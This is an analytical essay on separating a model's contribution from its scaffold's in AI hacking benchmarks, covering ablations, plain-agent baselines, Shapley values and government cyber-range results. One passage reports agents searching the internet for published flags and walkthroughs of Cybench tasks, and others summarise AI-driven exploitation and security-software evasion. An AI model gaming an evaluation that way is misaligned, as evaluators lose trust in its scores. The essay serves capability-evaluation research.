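A scaffold tuned on some tasks may not improve an agent's performance on new ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. A model repeatedly read records of an agent's attempts and rewrote the agent's scaffold. The researchers let the model learn from 45 tasks, used ten others to choose the best scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. On average, three models solved 63.2% of the held-out tasks with the original scaffold and the same share with the revised one. With only 34 tasks and two runs, the experiment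 could have missed a real gain of a few points, but it shows no sign of a large one.

When Wang and colleagues tuned and tested scaffolds on the same tasks, most of the apparent improvement came from having more attempts, not from better scaffolds. Over five rounds of revision, the agent solved 79% of the tasks at least once, but it solved 82% at least once when the original scaffold was run five times. The average for a single run rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%.

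People can fit a model's training to a benchmark too. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models whose developers had trained them further on tasks like those in SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported software problems. The training had raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On four other coding tests, the models did worse than before this training in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in ten, though many of the differences were small and came from single runs. Three of the four tests were built from a codebase that supplies nearly half of the SWE-bench tasks. The study concerns training rather than prompts, so it supports the argument about hacking scaffolds only by analogy.

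The evidence from games is more mixed than *ARC-AGI-3* suggests. The organisers hired researchers to build scaffolds with access to three games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest of the public set. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game is among the three the paper lists, so a scaffold can apparently transfer very well to one new task and not at all to another. The paper, however, concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. An average over many held-out tasks is safer evidence of transfer than one or two striking cases.

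Some differences between scaffolds have little to do with knowledge of the tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that swapping one general-purpose scaffold for another lowered a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. The weaker scaffold had mainly slowed the agent down, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

Fitting a scaffold to one task can also be an achievement of the AI system, if the system does the fitting. Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own memory, tools and instructions while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their additions after seeing the games and did not try to make them work elsewhere. These additions would have been a hidden human contribution if a person had written them, but the agents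 wrote them during the run, starting from a scaffold that people had carefully designed.

### Live competitions as a check on tuning

New competitions provide fresh tasks without anyone having to keep a set secret, and they prevent agents from finding published solutions. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), NIST's CAISI, a US government centre, reported in late 2025 that agents had searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs of Cybench tasks.

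In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions intended mainly for people. Two involved defending networks, and the other five were capture-the-flag contests. Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, 19 of 20 in a contest between AI agents and people, and 15 of 30 in an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb. It solved none in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results matter here for what they show about preparation.

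The challenges were new to Claude and to the staff who ran it, so nobody could have put their solutions into a prompt beforehand. Anthropic notes that a few days are too short to improve the model itself. In the contest against people, the researcher running Claude launched it 32 minutes late and then went back to moving house while it worked. Hints written for individual challenges are therefore unlikely to explain those 19 flags. Anthropic also reports all seven entries, including the two in which Claude solved no challenges, which rules out presenting the best of several results as typical.

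Live contests do not exclude all human help. Anthropic's staff could try new prompts while a contest was running, and they had prepared tools in advance. During part of PicoCTF, a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window and discussed them with Claude. Claude progressed most slowly in that period and much faster when it had direct access to Kali Linux, so the conversation does not seem to have been the main reason for its success. Contests also reuse familiar types of puzzle, so a team can prepare an agent for capture-the-flag contests in general. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 worry about this kind of domain-specific overfitting. A good result in a live contest is strong evidence against tuning to particular tasks, but much weaker evidence that the agent could attack a real company's network.

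### Attackers tune to their targets too

Supporters of strong elicitation can reasonably reply to the argument about researcher skill that real attackers also study their targets, try out prompts and rewrite the ones that fail. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* relies on a version of this reply. It accepts a single success in any set-up, on the expectation that an attacker with large computing resources could design an even better one.

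The reply succeeds when the claim is about what people could do with the model and attackers could do the same tuning without already having the solution. If the target runs publicly available software, attackers can install a copy and practise on it for as long as they like. The same tuning may also work on many targets. If 500 libraries use the same booking program, a one-sentence hint about booking numbers works against all of them, even if it doesn't help with the other tasks in a benchmark.

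The argument that attackers could do the same tuning fails when the tuning depended on things they don't have. Evaluators often have the official solution, a program that confirms the right flag, and a target they can reset after every mistake. Someone attacking a company's private web application has none of these, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm. The argument is also weak if a person has to find the flaw before writing the hint, because by then the attacker has done the hardest part and the model saves only the work of carrying out the attack.

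The reply also can't justify reporting the best of ten scores. In the example with 15 tasks, that score is 60%, which is too high for an attacker who tries one prompt on a target and succeeds 40% of the time, and too low for one who can try all ten and succeeds more than 99% of the time.

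## How can the model's share be separated from the scaffold's?

A comparison can show how much of a score depends on the model only if little else changes. Published results often come from hacking systems that differ in several ways. On the 104 web tasks from XBOW, for example, MAPTA solved 76.9% and a system called AWE solved 51.9%. But MAPTA ran on GPT-5 and AWE on Claude Sonnet 4, and *AWE* (2026) describes MAPTA's model as substantially more capable. The 25-point gap could come from the models, the scaffolds or both.

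### Three kinds of comparison

In an ablation, researchers remove one component. On the library site, they could delete the step that makes the agent compare two accounts, then count how many flags it still captures. The drop shows how much the rest of the system relied on that step. The drop doesn't show what the step would achieve alone, and it can mislead when another component does the same job. If an agent has two tools that can each send web requests, removing either one may not lower the count, although removing both would end the attack.

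Another option is to keep the model and replace the whole scaffold, for instance with an ordinary coding agent. This can change the score a lot. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of 500 problems on the programming test SWE-bench, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. Researchers also have to record the scaffold's version. One company submitted the same scaffold with the same model on three dates, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

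Researchers can also keep the scaffold and change the model. How much this changes the score depends on how many decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares scaffolds that leave different amounts of work to the model. When the scaffold carried out every critical step and the model only filled in templates, differences between models disappeared, much as they shrank with Incalmo. When the model did everything, differences appeared, but a weak model could fail either by making a bad decision or by getting a mechanical step wrong. Researchers could tell these failures apart by using a scaffold in which code did the mechanical work and the model made one decision.

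The most informative design combines the last two comparisons by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this for scientific work and notes that researchers rarely measure directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold. Tests of AI hacking usually cover only some of the combinations.

### A plain agent as the baseline

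The architecture residual is a way to use that incomplete evidence. If *P* is the specialised system's score and *C* is the score of a plain agent with a matched model, the residual is

Δ = *P* − *C*.

In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues calculated it for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, using those systems' published scores on the XBOW tasks.

They first had to choose a plain agent. They ran three coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, with GPT-5 and no security-specific changes. They then gave Codex two security prompts, and finally ran it on two newer models with its default prompt. In every condition, the agent attempted all 104 tasks twice.

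| Agent and prompt | Model | First pass | Second pass | Average | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default prompt | GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode, default prompt | GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 53.4% | 67 | 44 |
| Pi, default prompt | GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 50.0% | 65 | 39 |
| Codex, detailed security prompt | GPT-5 | 64 | 58 | 58.7% | 68 | 54 |
| Codex, whole-system security prompt | GPT-5 | 60 | 68 | 61.5% | 75 | 53 |
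| Codex, default prompt | GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 | 74 |
| Codex, default prompt | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 | 93 |

Codex did best of the three plain agents, partly because it kept trying for longer. A pass cost about $28 with Codex and $12 with either of the others. The choice of plain agent greatly affects the residual. MAPTA's is 9.6 points against Codex but would be 23.5 against OpenCode and 26.9 against Pi. A developer could therefore make a specialised scaffold look almost three times as valuable by comparing it with a weaker plain agent. Dhakal and colleagues used the strongest of the three, which is the hardest test for the specialised systems.

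Both security prompts lowered the average score and raised the cost. With the detailed prompt, Codex solved nine fewer tasks per pass on average, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. With the whole-system prompt, it solved six fewer, but the two passes using that prompt differed by eight tasks, so that drop is less certain. A better prompt might still have helped.

Even the plain agent contains a good deal of human work. OpenAI built Codex, including its default prompt, and the security tools came from Kali Linux. The residual measures only what the specialised system adds to a good general-purpose agent, so it excludes all of this work and is not the total human contribution.

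### How much of the residual is architecture?

With GPT-5, MAPTA scored 76.9%, 9.6 points above plain Codex on the same model. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0%, 5.2 points above plain Codex. Dhakal and colleagues treat a lead of up to 5 points as a practical tie, 5 to 15 as a sign that the architecture may help, and more than 15 as a substantial advantage. Both systems fall in the middle range, though PentestGPT V2 is only 0.2 points above the cutoff for a tie.

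Chance accounts for some of any such gap. Between Codex's two passes, 22 tasks changed outcome with GPT-5, 18 with GPT-5.2 and six with GPT-5.5. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, the outcome differs between two passes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single outcome. Half the number of tasks that changed outcome is therefore a rough estimate of the variance in the number solved in one pass. For GPT-5, the estimated variance is 11, so the standard deviation is about 3.3 tasks.

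MAPTA's developers report one pass, in which it solved 80 tasks. If MAPTA's results vary about as much as Codex's, the gap between that pass and the average of two Codex passes has a standard deviation of about four tasks. The observed gap of ten tasks is unlikely to be luck alone, but the true gap could plausibly be from two to 18 tasks.

MAPTA's 9.6 points cannot come from dividing the work between agents, although Dhakal and colleagues list multi-agent roles among its components. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) ran a single agent on the XBOW tasks, which could execute commands and Python code. They used the team of agents only in separate tests on real applications.

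Several other differences could explain part of the gap between MAPTA's and Codex's results. MAPTA used GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, while Codex used medium. David and Gervais also gave MAPTA a description of each task, which occasionally contained a hint about the flaw. The only input Dhakal and colleagues mention giving their agents is a web address. Each team also had to repair around 40 of the 104 tasks because the original software was out of date, so they may not have tested exactly the same targets.

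MAPTA's overall residual lead of ten tasks was also spread unevenly across types of flaw. It solved 11 of the 13 tasks on server-side template injection, in which an attacker misuses the software that assembles a web page, while Codex with GPT-5 averaged 6.5. But on cross-site scripting, the largest group with 23 tasks, MAPTA solved only 13 and Codex averaged 16.5.

PentestGPT V2's residual may be smaller than it looks. The text of *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) gives 85% as the best of three passes and 83% as the mean, though a table in the paper labels 85% as a mean. The Codex figure is an average, so 83% is the fairer number to compare with it, and the residual is then about three points. That is a practical tie on Dhakal and colleagues' scale and could be due to chance. PentestGPT V2 scored only 76% when its developers switched off GPT-5.2's extended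 "thinking" mode. That one setting changed the score by more than either version of the residual, so a fair comparison has to use the same model settings as well as the same model.

The developers' own ablation gives a very different estimate of how much their scaffold adds, at 31 percentage points. GPT-5.2 with a raw command line and a simple prompt solved 54% of the XBOW tasks. Adding 38 tools with structured instructions and a library of attack knowledge raised this to 68%. The score rose to 77% with a planner that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack, and to 85% with a structured memory.

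But plain Codex with the same model solved 79.8% without any of these security-specific parts. Most of the 31 points may therefore come from things a good general-purpose agent also provides, such as a reliable way to run code and keep track of results. The ablation measures how much PentestGPT V2 improves on its own stripped-down version, and the residual measures how much it improves on the best alternative Dhakal and colleagues tested. The residual matters more to a buyer or an attacker who can already use Codex.

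In the same paper, four older hacking systems solved between 50% and 61% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-5.2, which is 19 to 30 points below plain Codex's score. The two sets of scores come from different studies, but the gap suggests that a scaffold designed for hacking can do considerably worse than one designed for programming.

Dhakal and colleagues also compare the published scores with the number of tasks that Codex solved at least once in two passes. Codex solved 81 with GPT-5, one more than MAPTA, and 92 with GPT-5.2, or 88.5%, which is above PentestGPT V2's best pass. Someone who can try again may not need a specialised scaffold to cover as many tasks. But the comparison gives Codex twice as many attempts, and its two passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, while MAPTA's single pass cost $21. MAPTA's design, or some other difference in its set-up, made it more efficient.

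Changing the model had a larger effect than either residual. With the same Codex scaffold, the average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, a gain of 25 points. The spending limit also rose, from 75 cents per task to $1.50 and then $5, so Dhakal and colleagues counted only the tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved for 75 cents or less. It had solved 89 within that limit, so the larger budget explains little of the improvement. The check is imperfect because an agent stopped at 75 cents in a new run might have taken a different path.

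A more serious problem for this comparison is that the tasks were public. David and Gervais searched for published solutions in 2025 and found none, but the tasks were already online. Even with random flags, a model could recognise a task and recall how the site works. If newer models had seen more material about the benchmark in training, some of the 25 points would reflect memory rather than skill. All three models and Codex came from OpenAI, so models from other companies might have gained less from this scaffold.

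Dhakal and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive because they did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2. A rerun with identical tasks, reasoning settings and spending limits would show how much of each residual remains. The existing figures support the narrower conclusion that a good plain agent accounts for most of both systems' scores.

### Taking away tools, knowledge and effort

Ablations within a single study avoid many of these problems because the same team runs every condition. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports one such ablation. The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models, labelled E and F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and 79 tasks from InterCode. Each model had ten attempts per task.

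The standard scaffold offered tools for running commands and Python code. In separate tests, the institutes removed either the command tools or the Python tool and left everything else unchanged. Neither removal had a statistically significant effect on the success rate. The command shell and Python were both still installed, so the models usually worked around the missing tool by starting Python from the command line or running commands from inside a Python script.

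The effect was much clearer in token use. Without the Python tool on InterCode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. With a tighter budget, the same ablation might have reduced their success rates. The experiment also tested only whether a convenient tool mattered, not whether the models could work without Python or a command line at all. Seah and colleagues recommend removing the programs completely in future tests.

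The institutes also tried two other prompts, one that asked for more explicit reasoning and one that added a worked example. Model E's average on InterCode fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The full statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt. The benchmark mattered far more, since both models solved only around a tenth of Cybench.

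These results are only weak evidence that tools and prompts make no difference. The exercise covered two models and a handful of changes, and the uncertainty was large. Technical faults, such as missing files or a lack of internet access, appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. An agent that fails because a file is missing will fail with any prompt, so these faults can hide a component's effect.

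Supplied knowledge mattered more in a test from November 2026. In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents could run an attack program on a Windows computer without the security software stopping it. Each condition had 18 runs, one for each combination of six security products and three attack programs. They varied the supplied knowledge, the scaffold and the reasoning effort for two models. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18.

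| What the researchers varied | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: full, partial, none | 15, 13, 9 | 17, 15, 13 |
| Scaffold: Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode | 15, 15, 15 | 17, 17, 16 |
| Reasoning effort: low, medium, high | 11, 14, 14 | 17, 16, 16 |

The full version of the knowledge was a curated collection of public methods with explanations and code. The partial version kept the code but removed the explanatory files, and the last version was only a short label. Across both models, successes fell from 32 of 36 with the full collection to 22 of 36 without it. Much of either model's drop could be due to chance, but a combined drop this large would be unlikely if the collection made no difference.

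Selection may have exaggerated the drop slightly. Yuan and colleagues chose these two models because they had done best in the main experiment, then reused those same runs, in which the models may have been a little lucky, as the full-knowledge condition. The agents without the collection still had some help. They could search the web if their scaffold allowed it, and the published opening prompt recommends a general type of solution. The 22 successes therefore do not measure the models' unaided knowledge.

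Changing the scaffold barely affected the number of successes, but all three scaffolds were general-purpose coding agents, so the result is little evidence of how much a scaffold built for this task would add. The number of repairs varied much more. GLM succeeded in 15 runs with each scaffold, but it needed 212 rounds of repairs with Codex, 34 with Claude Code and 11 with OpenCode. DeepSeek, by contrast, needed the fewest repairs with Codex, at three, and 12 with each of the others.

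More reasoning effort may have helped GLM, which went from 11 successes to 14, but not DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only one of the models would have reached a different conclusion about effort.

### When the shares do not add up

It is tempting to turn such results into a statement like "the model supplied 60% of the score and the scaffold 40%". This works only if each part adds the same amount whatever it is combined with. Suppose that a weak and a strong model both take a test with a plain scaffold and with a specialised one, and get these scores:

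| | Plain scaffold | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 15 |
| Strong model | 30 | 80 |

The specialised scaffold raises the weak model's score by 5 points and the strong model's by 50. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 20 points with the plain scaffold and 65 with the specialised one. Perhaps the specialised scaffold suggests good attacks that only the strong model can carry out. An evaluator would call the scaffold nearly useless after testing only the weak model, but would say it more than doubles the score after testing only the strong one.

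Ablations of the best combination have the same problem. Replacing the specialised scaffold with the plain one lowers the score by 50 points, and replacing the strong model with the weak one lowers it by 65. These drops add up to 115 points, more than the whole score of 80. From the worst combination, the strong model alone adds 20 points and the specialised scaffold alone adds 5, but together they add 70. The extra 45 points appear only when the two are combined, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

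One way to divide the 70 points is to average over the order of the improvements. If the model improves first, it adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 50. If the scaffold improves first, it adds 5 and the model then adds 65. The averages are

model: (20 + 65)/2 = 42.5 points

scaffold: (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points

and they add up to 70. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It is the only method with four properties that *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares from two separate tests can be added together.

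The average accounts for every point without favouring whichever part came first, but it is less useful for predicting what a change of scaffold will do. In this example, changing the scaffold raises the score by either 5 or 50 points, depending on the model, and never by the average of 27.5. Someone deciding whether to release a specialised scaffold therefore needs to know which models people will use with it.

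The average splits the 45 points that come from the combination in half, without determining how much each part contributed to them. The model gets the 20 points it earns alone plus half of the 45, and the scaffold gets its 5 plus the other half. *CO-GRAFT* (2026), a study of how training improves different parts of a search agent, warns that such a single figure no longer shows which gains depended on several parts at once. The average is easy to interpret for one small model in the study because the interactions were negligible. Improved reasoning alone raised that model's score by 18.8 points, close to its Shapley value of 20.6.

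The shares also depend on the starting point. If the weak model had scored zero in both scaffolds and the strong model's scores were unchanged, the model's share would rise to 55 points and the scaffold's would fall to 25. A report that gives only the shares hides this choice, so it is more informative to include the four original scores, which take up hardly more space.

Models and scaffolds do interact in real agents, though not always in the direction of this example. In BypassGym, the knowledge collection added six successes for GLM and four for the stronger DeepSeek, perhaps because it supplied knowledge that the weaker model lacked. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on questions that require several pieces of information. Asking a small Llama model to evaluate its own work after each step lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212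 when it already had tools. The same instruction raised a larger Llama model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. The larger model's gain comes from a single set of runs, but the small model still showed a loss when averaged over ten sets.

A component's share can be negative, which a pie chart could not show. For the small model, an instruction to plan had a Shapley value of −0.029, so on average it made the agent worse.

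Interactions may still be small enough to ignore in some cases. Liu found that giving each component a fixed effect explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations for the small model. That calculation did not test whether the effects stay the same for other models, and the reversal with the larger Llama suggests that they don't. *Coding Agents Have Converged* gave each model and each scaffold a fixed effect, and the sum of the two explained 98.9% of the variation in SWE-bench scores. But the calculation used 16 adjustable numbers to fit only 20 combinations, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

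Running more tasks does not solve the problem if the researchers use only one scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks, covering work such as programming, web browsing and customer service. They asked how well each benchmark's ranking would hold up under similar tasks and scaffolds. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models it is

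reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*k* + *E*/(*nk*)),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of scaffolds. *M* is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, *S* the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds, and *E* the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*n* and *E*/(*nk*) but leaves *S*/*k* unchanged. If *S* is as large as *M*, even an unlimited number of tasks cannot raise the reliability above 0.5 with one scaffold. With four scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.8.

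On the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues examined, rankings of complete systems (a fixed model in a fixed scaffold) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised that by at most about 0.10. Dhakal and colleagues' 104 tasks can therefore be enough to compare GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 inside Codex, but only tests in other scaffolds can show whether the gaps between the models would be the same there.

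## Do hand-built scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Some researchers expect the share of a hacking score that comes from human work to fall with each generation of models, because stronger models can do more of what scaffolds used to do. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, describe this shift in their own field, where researchers gradually replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones and more capable models. They ask whether hacking scaffolds are only a stopgap for weak models or whether the task will always need them.

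If hand-built scaffolds matter less as models improve, a specialised scaffold should add fewer points to a plain agent's score with a newer model than with an older one. Testing this takes four scores, one for each model with each scaffold, as in the earlier example. Progress by plain agents isn't enough to establish it. Plain Codex's score on the XBOW tasks rose from 67.3% to 92.3% over three models, but Dhakal and colleagues had no specialised system to compare with plain Codex on the newest model.

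### What a newer model could take over

On the library site, an older model may need a line in the prompt about booking numbers, while a newer one may try another number without it. Other kinds of help could also become unnecessary. Incalmo's five tasks kept weak models from wasting time on irrelevant commands, but a model that plans well doesn't need that restriction. A model that detects its own mistakes needs less code to check its commands, and one that can also exploit a known flaw from memory doesn't need a database of exploits.

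Newer models can also keep track of longer attacks, though scaffolds still help them do so. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens on a simulated company network. It used a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with Kali Linux and some extra hacking tools. But the scaffold also used context compaction, which condensed the agent's history so the run could continue.

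### The Equifax network without the toolkit

Incalmo's simulated networks allow a fairly direct comparison of older and newer models. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that no model had completed an attack on any of the ten networks without Incalmo, and that only Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got even a single file out of one. In January 2026, the company published a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only a command line and the standard tools of Kali Linux. Anthropic compared one of its attacks on the copy of the Equifax network with two attempts by Sonnet 3.5:

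| Phase | Sonnet 3.5, command line | Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the servers | Searched its own machine and gave up | Requested a scan, which the toolkit ran | Ran its own scan in about two minutes |
| Recognise the flaw | Not reached | Toolkit did it | Recalled the flaw from memory |
| Break in | Not reached | Toolkit did it | Wrote the exploit |
| Take the data | Not reached | 48 database files | At least two database files |

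Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 looked for passwords on the machine it started from, decided it was in a "highly restricted environment" and stopped without scanning the network. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a demonstration program that comes with Apache Struts and immediately named the flaw. After breaking in, it found keys on the web server and sent its commands through that server to reach databases it could not contact directly.

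The comparison cannot support Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 3.5 entirely lacked the ability to write such an exploit, because the model never got far enough to need one. Singer and colleagues' ablation is evidence against that conclusion. When reliable code handled the other tasks, Sonnet 3.5 could sometimes move to a new machine without a ready-made exploit. On the Equifax network, it failed to plan well and recover from a bad start, so better planning may explain as much of Sonnet 4.5's success as better knowledge does.

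Memory clearly helped Sonnet 4.5 too. The Struts flaw is famous, and Anthropic describes the attack as reproducing an existing exploit. The model had learned in training what Incalmo keeps in its database. But a model can remember only flaws that were written about before its training data ended, whereas people can add a new exploit to a database at any time.

The newer model's success was also limited. Sonnet 4.5 took data from the Equifax network in two of five trials, and it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested. In a post quoted in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026), Anthropic says that the model succeeds without Incalmo on "a minority of the networks". Anthropic also says that the model can take all the simulated personal data from the Equifax network, although the run in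 the comparison is credited with only "2+" files.

Knowing the Struts exploit was apparently not always enough. Seven of the ten networks in the earlier study have that flaw. If the nine networks in the follow-up come from those ten, at least two of the five where Sonnet 4.5 got stuck have it.

The comparison is missing one of its four scores, the one for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo. If Incalmo still works on the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 gets stuck without it, the gain from Incalmo has shrunk but is still large.

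### A scaffold of 630 lines

Happe and Cito built Cochise, a small scaffold with 630 lines of code, so that researchers could compare more elaborate scaffolds against it. By their count, Incalmo's core has 4,902 lines and the core of CAI, another hacking system, has 9,100. PentestGPT's core has 1,822, but it runs on top of Claude Code, whose code they did not count.

Cochise starts with control of a Kali Linux machine inside the target network, as if an attacker had already got in. A planner keeps a written list of tasks and chooses the next one for an executor, which issues commands, corrects those that fail and returns a summary. The software then discards the executor and its history, which keeps costs down and stops mistakes in one attempt from affecting the next. Only the planner retains information from the whole attack. Both parts use the same kind of language model, and neither has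 a library of ready-made attack steps like Incalmo's.

Happe and Cito ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash five times each against Game of Active Directory, a practice network with five Windows servers and three domains (groups of accounts and machines administered together). Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs. Opus compromised about 38 accounts per hour and Gemini 16, but Opus cost $21.35 per hour and Gemini $1.75. The speeds varied a lot between runs.

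This is good evidence that a strong model doesn't need thousands of lines of hacking code to take over a badly maintained network. But the number of lines is only a rough measure of human help. On the library site, a single line could reveal the answer, and in Cochise much of the useful code is in Kali's tools rather than in the scaffold.

Happe and Cito argue that the offensive ability comes from the models, since the scaffold is so small. This slightly overstates the case, given their own pilot runs with mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler scaffold with no way to manage a long attack. It made the first break-in but got no further through the network. They treat this as a result about one model at one time, and they expect the amount of scaffolding needed to keep shrinking. But the result suggests that even a planner of a few hundred lines can make a large difference.

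They expect scaffolds to remain useful for smaller models. Organisations that care about privacy or want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers may prefer models they can run themselves, and these are often less capable. Incalmo's results with small models support this argument. Scaffolds also have uses that don't raise the score, such as logging each decision in a standard form, blocking dangerous actions and keeping an agent from changing its own code or records.

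### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, can be used to compare several generations of models. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Another range, Zero Energy, is newer and much better protected. The table shows how many attempts on each range completed the whole attack.

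| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

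AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped. The first version failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed it in three of ten attempts.

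Openly available models are some way behind the leading American ones. When NIST, a US government agency, tested models on The Last Ones, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved a range that, unlike earlier ones, had no weak path planted for them to find. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve it, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

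Nobody had planned a route through the network, so prompts and attack tools could not have been written to fit one, which rules out the kind of tailoring seen in Incalmo's exploit database. The models also built and repaired their own tools during the attack, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Scaffold designers used to do much of that work in advance.

The models did have some advantages. AISI had switched off their safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error was accidental human help, and a reader who saw only the 12 successes would credit its effect to the model.

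The models improved very quickly in these results, but the tests compared models rather than scaffolds, so they can't show how the gain from specialised scaffolds has changed. For example, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved Zero Energy with better tools.

### How a gain can shrink, move or go unseen

A specialised scaffold can add at most 7.7 percentage points to the score of a plain agent that solves 92.3% of the tasks. If the plain agent succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts, the scaffold can only make the attack faster or cheaper. The measured gain will therefore fall as a test gets too easy, even if the scaffold is just as useful as before.

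Suppose a scaffold halves the number of mistakes a model makes. An older model gets each step of an attack right 90% of the time on its own and 95% of the time with the scaffold. A newer model manages 98% and 99%. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attack, the success rates are:

| Model and set-up | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model alone | 90% | 35% | 1% |
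| Older model with scaffold | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| Newer model alone | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| Newer model with scaffold | 99% | 90% | 61% |

With the newer model, the scaffold helps less on the easier task and more on the harder one. Its gain falls from 25 points to 9 on the ten-step attack and rises from 7 to 24 on the 50-step attack. The older model was too weak to benefit much on the longer attack, while the newer one is good enough that halving its mistakes often makes the attack succeed.

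On the one-step task, the newer model gains only one point from the scaffold, which a test with a few dozen tasks could not detect. An evaluator who had only this test might conclude that the scaffold was useless.

The gain would really have shrunk if the scaffold no longer prevented mistakes, for example because the newer model had a 98% chance of completing each step with or without it. The scaffold would then add nothing, however long the task. To distinguish this from the other two cases, evaluators would need to run both set-ups on tasks that the plain agent still fails fairly often.

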